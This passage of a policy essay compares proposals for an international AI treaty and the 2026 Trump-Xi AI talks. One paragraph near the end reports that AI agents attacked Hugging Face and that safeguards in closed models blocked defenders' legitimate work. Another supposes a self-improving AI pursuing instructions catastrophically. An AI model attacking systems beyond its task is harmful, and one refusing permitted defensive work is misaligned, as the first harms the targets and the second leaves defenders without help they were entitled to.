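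Two better-known appeals are much shorter and leave the institutions to governments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people supported in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Governments will almost certainly miss that date, since Guerreschi's hoped-for treaty and Guterres's framework are both still only appeals. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Both appeals have impressive lists of signatories, but people can sign a few sentences without supporting any particular treaty or organization.

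| Proposal | What it would control | Who would decide | Superintelligence | Enforcement | Uptake by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition (2024) | Research, training and use of dangerous AI | Originally an assembly of states; now a process led by the US and China | Banned; the Lab builds AI that people can control | Global safety agency | Ten member NGOs; no public government backing |
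| IAEA for AI (OpenAI's leaders and Guterres, 2023) | Projects above a capability or computing limit | Member states | Allowed under supervision | Inspections and audits | No agency; Guterres wants a broader framework within a year |
| CERN for AI (European Commission, 2025) | Its own research and computing | EU institutions and member states | No rule | None | EU funding |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Member states; voting rules left open | Only one facility could build it, if safe | Limits on cloud computing and chip exports | No government sponsor |
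| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI, 2024) | Development that could lead to superintelligence | International commission | Banned for 20 years | Commission and tribunal | British parliamentarians back ControlAI's broader campaign |
| PauseAI (since 2023) | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, or likely to surpass GPT-4 | International agency | Paused until safe | Safety tests before training or release can go on | Protests and a letter from British politicians; no pause |
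| AITreaty.org (2023) and Bilge's draft | Training above 10²³ FLOP | Treaty members | No training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Compliance commission | Hundreds of expert signatures |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | Large training runs and dangerous research | Coalition led by the US and China | Banned until safe | Chip tracking and research bans | Conference publication; no government sponsor |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project, 2026) | Rapid self-improvement of AI | US and Chinese governments | Delayed to 2040 | Joint regulation and verification | Press coverage; no government sponsor |

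### How the treaty would be made

MIRI has written the articles of a treaty and left it to diplomats to persuade governments to negotiate. The coalition's original plan instead specified how states would choose delegates, weight votes and approve a charter, and left the assembly to write the text. None of the other plans has as detailed a procedure for giving smaller countries a say in the drafting. The procedure attracted some interest. In March 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative consulted the Geneva UN missions of four African and South American states, which it did not name, but no state has publicly joined.

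*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* also proposes starting with smaller countries, but its plan relies on pressure. A group of middle-sized states would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside the agreement, then impose sanctions and eventually full economic isolation on those that still refused to cooperate. For verification, the group could use the rules in MIRI's draft. The coalition's Geneva plan mainly offered rewards, such as a favored place in the Lab, and had no comparable answer to a superpower that stayed away.

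The coalition has moved closer to MIRI and the AI Futures Project by asking Trump and Xi to lead. But unlike them, it wants a permanent organization that would also build AI and share the profits.

### Sanders and other appeals to Trump

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, is the best-known American politician to ask for a similar deal. On 20 September 2026, Sanders (2026) wrote that Trump could make "the deal of the century" by negotiating a comprehensive treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. His model was the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s. He did not ask for a global authority like the one Baruch proposed.

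Sanders had already announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 3 September. His Senate office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence abroad. Congress has not passed such a ban. Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders was still urging his colleagues to act in a later Senate speech.

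Neither Bernie Sanders's post nor the announcement of the bill mentions the coalition. The dates also give little reason to suspect that it influenced him without acknowledgment. On 11 May, in his Senate office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders called for progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. The coalition's open letter to Trump is dated 12 May. The coalition had been campaigning before then, so its ideas could have reached him another way, but there is no evidence that they did.

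The shared phrase is weak evidence too. Journalists and officials had used "deal of the century" for Trump's Middle East peace plan years earlier, and Jason Hausenloy used it for an AI deal in RealClearWire in July 2025, two months before Guerreschi's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone hoping to flatter a president proud of his dealmaking might choose the same words. In an opinion piece, Dugan, an independent AI researcher, promised "the deal of the millennium" and a "Big Beautiful Treaty", with a jointly funded US-Chinese task force against rogue AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* also appealed to Trump's skill as a dealmaker and urged him to seek an AI agreement when Xi visited Washington in September.

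Hausenloy, who also co-wrote MAGIC with two others, called in 2023 for one international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Two years later he asked Trump for a deal with China that did not include a laboratory. Guerreschi also appealed to Trump that year, but kept the global organization in his plan.

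## Could such a treaty be agreed, enforced and trusted with so much power?

Guerreschi's plan still includes a global organization, which makes it harder to agree on than a simple deal between two governments and more dangerous if it goes wrong. Hardly anyone has published these objections to the coalition itself. Most critics were writing about the 1946 Baruch Plan, similar proposals for AI, or the talks between the US and China.

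### Lessons from 1946

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the early atomic negotiations for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that an extremely dangerous technology can lead to broad support for radical schemes, but that this support can be weak and cynical. The ten-to-none vote for Baruch's proposals fits that description, because the governments that voted yes risked little while the Soviet Union still refused.

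Guerreschi blames the vetoes for the failure. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a better voting procedure would not have been enough, because some governments might have withdrawn their support once they had to make concessions. Governments would also still have disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. An AI treaty has the same difficulty, because American companies are ahead and might have to stop before anyone had shown that inspectors could catch a secret Chinese project.

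Zaidi and Dafoe also warned that secrecy can do harm and that technical experts need political skill. They found that the public can push governments toward cooperation, but is often poorly informed and easy to manipulate. The coalition has taken the advice about political skill seriously, but its strategy now depends on private conversations and makes little use of public pressure.

Spying can also weaken support for a treaty. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada hardened American opinion against sharing atomic knowledge. In November 2026, an alleged spying scandal around the chipmaker Nvidia emboldened members of Congress who want stricter export controls on China, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

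### Could inspectors catch cheats?

An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which come from large and distinctive plants. Inspectors can measure the material and notice if some is missing. A finished AI model is a computer file, which an employee or a hacker can copy without anything going missing.

Many developers also let anyone download their models for free. Almost all of China's models are open, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). People who download an open model can change it without the developer's knowledge. Even if a treaty banned future models, it could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

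Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs many thousands of them, housed in data centers that use a lot of electricity. A register of chips and regular inspections of data centers would make a run of that size hard to hide.

But an inspector who knows where a chip is may not know who is using it. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centers abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. The rule covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, Business Standard reported. Inspectors would therefore need some way to see what the chips were doing. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would use network taps, which monitor the data moving through a data center's connections.

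Inspection would get harder every year as AI systems took less computing to train. If programmers halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, which is PauseAI's proposed limit, would take about 10²² in ten years, a thousandth as much. The treaty organization would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller computers, whereas atomic inspectors never faced such a rapid fall in the plutonium needed for a bomb.

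For this reason, the AI Futures Project also wants to limit research on algorithms. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, it argued that people can't be made to forget a discovery and that algorithms are hard to keep from secret projects. Krier, who works at an AI company and once worked for the British government, had cited the research group Epoch AI, which found that better algorithms have become relatively less important since about 2018, as developers used more computing power. If that continues, limits on chips would work for longer.

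Inspectors could probably detect the largest training runs for some years. The coalition needs more than that, because Guerreschi accepts only a treaty that reliably prevents superintelligence. Monitoring equipment certified by its IT Security Agency could help, but it would not stop an efficient new training method from spreading.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The coalition assumes that Trump and Xi could agree on a strong treaty if the right people persuaded Trump. Their three meetings between May and November 2026 provide some evidence to test this assumption.

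The summit that the coalition had expected in April took place in Beijing in mid-May, just after the date of its open letter to Trump. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

They held the first round in September, around a meeting in New York between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The American side proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In the same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). Two days later he wrote that he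 wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Within hours, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The Washington summit that followed produced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Neither limits what anyone may build, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

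The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so his willingness to discuss it does not show that he wants to discuss superintelligence in the coalition's sense, let alone ban it.

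In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on the day of the meeting, Trump told a gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, as Business Standard quotes him. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters for domestic law, since a president could oppose global rules and still accept American ones. It matters less for the coalition, because its treaty would be both robust and global.

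Later that day Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump listed superintelligence with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. He added that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

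Neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding on military AI will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding extends a 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments can evidently cooperate on AI while they fight over chips, which is better for the coalition than if they refused to talk at all. But Trump has accepted only steps that require little of him, and he has spoken against international limits on AI at every recent opportunity. His conduct supports the LessWrong critic's prediction that he would keep rejecting treaties.

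### What analysts expect

In *AI Safety*, a collection of comments from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted that the Washington summit would make little progress. Kevin Allison expected a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks at best, because he thought Beijing's overriding concern was to protect the Communist Party. The summit's results closely matched his prediction. Elly Rostoum noted that a mid-2010s agreement between the United States and China to stop hacking each other was "pretty much gone".

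Their colleague Emily Otto saw more common ground, arguing that either government would try frantically to stop an AI system that began to improve itself and pursue its instructions in a catastrophic way. This is the collection's most useful argument for the coalition because it gives both governments a selfish reason to accept limits. Otto wanted the United States to set an example by forbidding its laboratories to fully automate AI research.

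Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander advised against seeking a binding treaty. They wanted technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and making them safer, with each country adopting what it found useful and demanding nothing in return. They were cautious partly because of a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander disagreed with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.

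In a TIME article, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks but thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) likewise advised against relying on the two leaders to do so, but did not rule it out. Even the more hopeful analysts did not predict a treaty like the coalition's.

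Guerreschi could reply that small steps will take too long. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might become possible after the two sides have gradually built up trust, which could take many years. If superintelligence is only a few years away, their approach may come too late. That is a good reason to ask for more now, but it doesn't make Trump or Xi more likely to agree. A serious accident might, and a treaty drafted in advance would then be valuable.

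### Could anyone trust a single authority?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp weighed the case for a single central body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), four years before the coalition began. They found that such a body could use resources efficiently, gain political influence and stop countries from seeking out the weakest rules. But it could also be slow and brittle, and strict rules might discourage countries from joining. They concluded that a well-designed central institution could be better than many separate ones, but a badly designed one that governments could no longer change could be worse.

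The coalition's design has a conflict of interest that no published critic seems to have pointed out. The organization that decides which AI is too dangerous to build would also include a Lab that competes with private developers, and the member states would share the Lab's profits. This would give them a financial reason to call a rival's system unsafe, and give the first members a reason to hold on to their temporary advantages.

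The IT Security Agency poses a different risk, also inferred from the coalition's documents. If every government used the equipment the agency certified, one hidden flaw could expose all their negotiations and much of the monitoring system. Guerreschi's 2023 plan had three separate organizations, which would at least have put some distance between the regulator and the Lab.

In his criticism of Plan A, Krier argued more broadly against centralized power. He said that states had made the horrors of the past possible more often than businesses had. He argued that tools such as network taps, and the power to shut down 90 percent of the computing used for training, could give a government the means of repression. He thought the plan's inspection system was designed to catch rule-breakers rather than officials who abused the rules. He preferred trial and error, with special precautions for a few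 dangers such as biological weapons.

The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A has no central planner. It would leave several companies at the frontier and publish their research methods, so that outsiders could check the regulators' decisions. The team also argued that the American government already has most of the powers Krier fears. It can order companies to serve national defense or use export controls to block their products.

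A recent case supports them. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June 2026 the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company responded by withdrawing the public one altogether. The government later lifted the controls on that model.

But one reader objected that a president uses up political capital on orders under these powers and may lose in court, and that these obstacles protect people from abuse. In the discussion under the reply, a team member conceded that Plan A would involve governments more than they are now, and that this would be a downside for anyone who expects them to use the power badly. The team viewed criticism from Richard Ngo and Tom Davidson more favorably, calling it constructive. Krier pointed readers to Ngo's work on the centralization of power.

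Much of this dispute depends on how fast AI will become dangerous. Trial and error works when people survive their mistakes and have time to correct them. The AI Futures team thinks that, without a slowdown, developers would have only months to learn how to control superintelligence, so Plan A's extra ten years would allow more trial and error. Krier doubts that AI will advance so suddenly.

Krier was not writing about the coalition, but his objection applies more strongly to the coalition's plan than to Plan A. Plan A relies on private companies and public access to research, while the coalition would put rule-making, enforcement and a leading laboratory in one organization.

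In the long video interview listed by the Lifeboat Foundation, Guerreschi called fears of dictatorship very reasonable and argued that global power is already highly concentrated, with largely unaccountable surveillance. He wants a federal, democratic system in which citizens would help approve targeted surveillance, much as they help run elections. He would also use democratic procedures to oversee chipmaking.

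Citizen oversight is one of the better ideas in the plan, and it could make secret abuse harder. But it would not prevent the organization from defining "safe AI" in favor of its own Lab. Preventing that would require an independent court, like the tribunal in ControlAI's plan.

It is true that power is already concentrated, but those who hold it are rivals, and people can sometimes turn from one to another. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and safeguards in closed American models blocked the defenders' work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the defenders used an open Chinese model instead. A single authority that allowed only models it had approved might have left them without that choice.

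### Who may write the rules?

Guerreschi's own campaign made one of the clearest arguments against a treaty by a few powerful governments. In 2024, *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* criticized the American-led effort to write rules with liberal democracies and rich autocracies while leaving out dozens of states, including China. Such a treaty would need compliance from countries that had no part in it, and if it worked, it would concentrate power and wealth in very few hands.

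Many smaller states share the worry. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched that July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies, according to Roytburg. Pakistan was objecting to American chip controls and strict regulation, not to the coalition, which proposed a shared Lab partly to address that complaint. In 2024 the campaign reported formal interest from the UN mission of a regional organization with more than 30 member states, though interest is not a commitment to join.

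The proposed voting system would have given these countries real influence, but it would be hard to persuade the United States to accept it. The campaign never published a full formula, so the figures here assume that every country joins and that population and GDP count equally. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and a quarter of its output, so it would start with about 15 percent of the votes. China has about 17 percent of each and would start with about 17 percent. As the weight of GDP fell to zero, the American share would drop to 4 percent while China's stayed the same. No published critic has made this point.

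Guerreschi's later approach avoids the problem by starting with Trump and Xi. He argues that no treaty can work without the two main powers, and he is right. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nearly every country eventually joined, which weakens his old objection that other states would refuse rules they had not helped to write. But that treaty also left five countries with a privileged right to nuclear weapons, and many of the others still resent it. An AI treaty like it could give two governments a lasting privilege over a much more useful technology.

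The coalition's reliance on private appeals tailored to each target's profile adds to the concern, because most of the eight billion people affected by the rules will never learn what the coalition told the president's friends or what officials said in its private consultations. The critics on LessWrong asked only whether these appeals would work. Lobbyists do similar things every day, and there is nothing wrong with choosing arguments that a listener will care about, but the practice is harder to defend as a way of shaping rules for the whole world.

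A two-power agreement could still lead to something fairer if it covered only the most urgent dangers, expired after a few years and committed both governments to an open assembly. The two governments would have a practical reason to include others, since inspectors would need the cooperation of countries where much of the world's computing power is located. But Guerreschi's 2026 appeal does not ask Trump and Xi to commit to an open assembly. Once they had a treaty that suited them, they would have little reason to let everyone else rewrite it.
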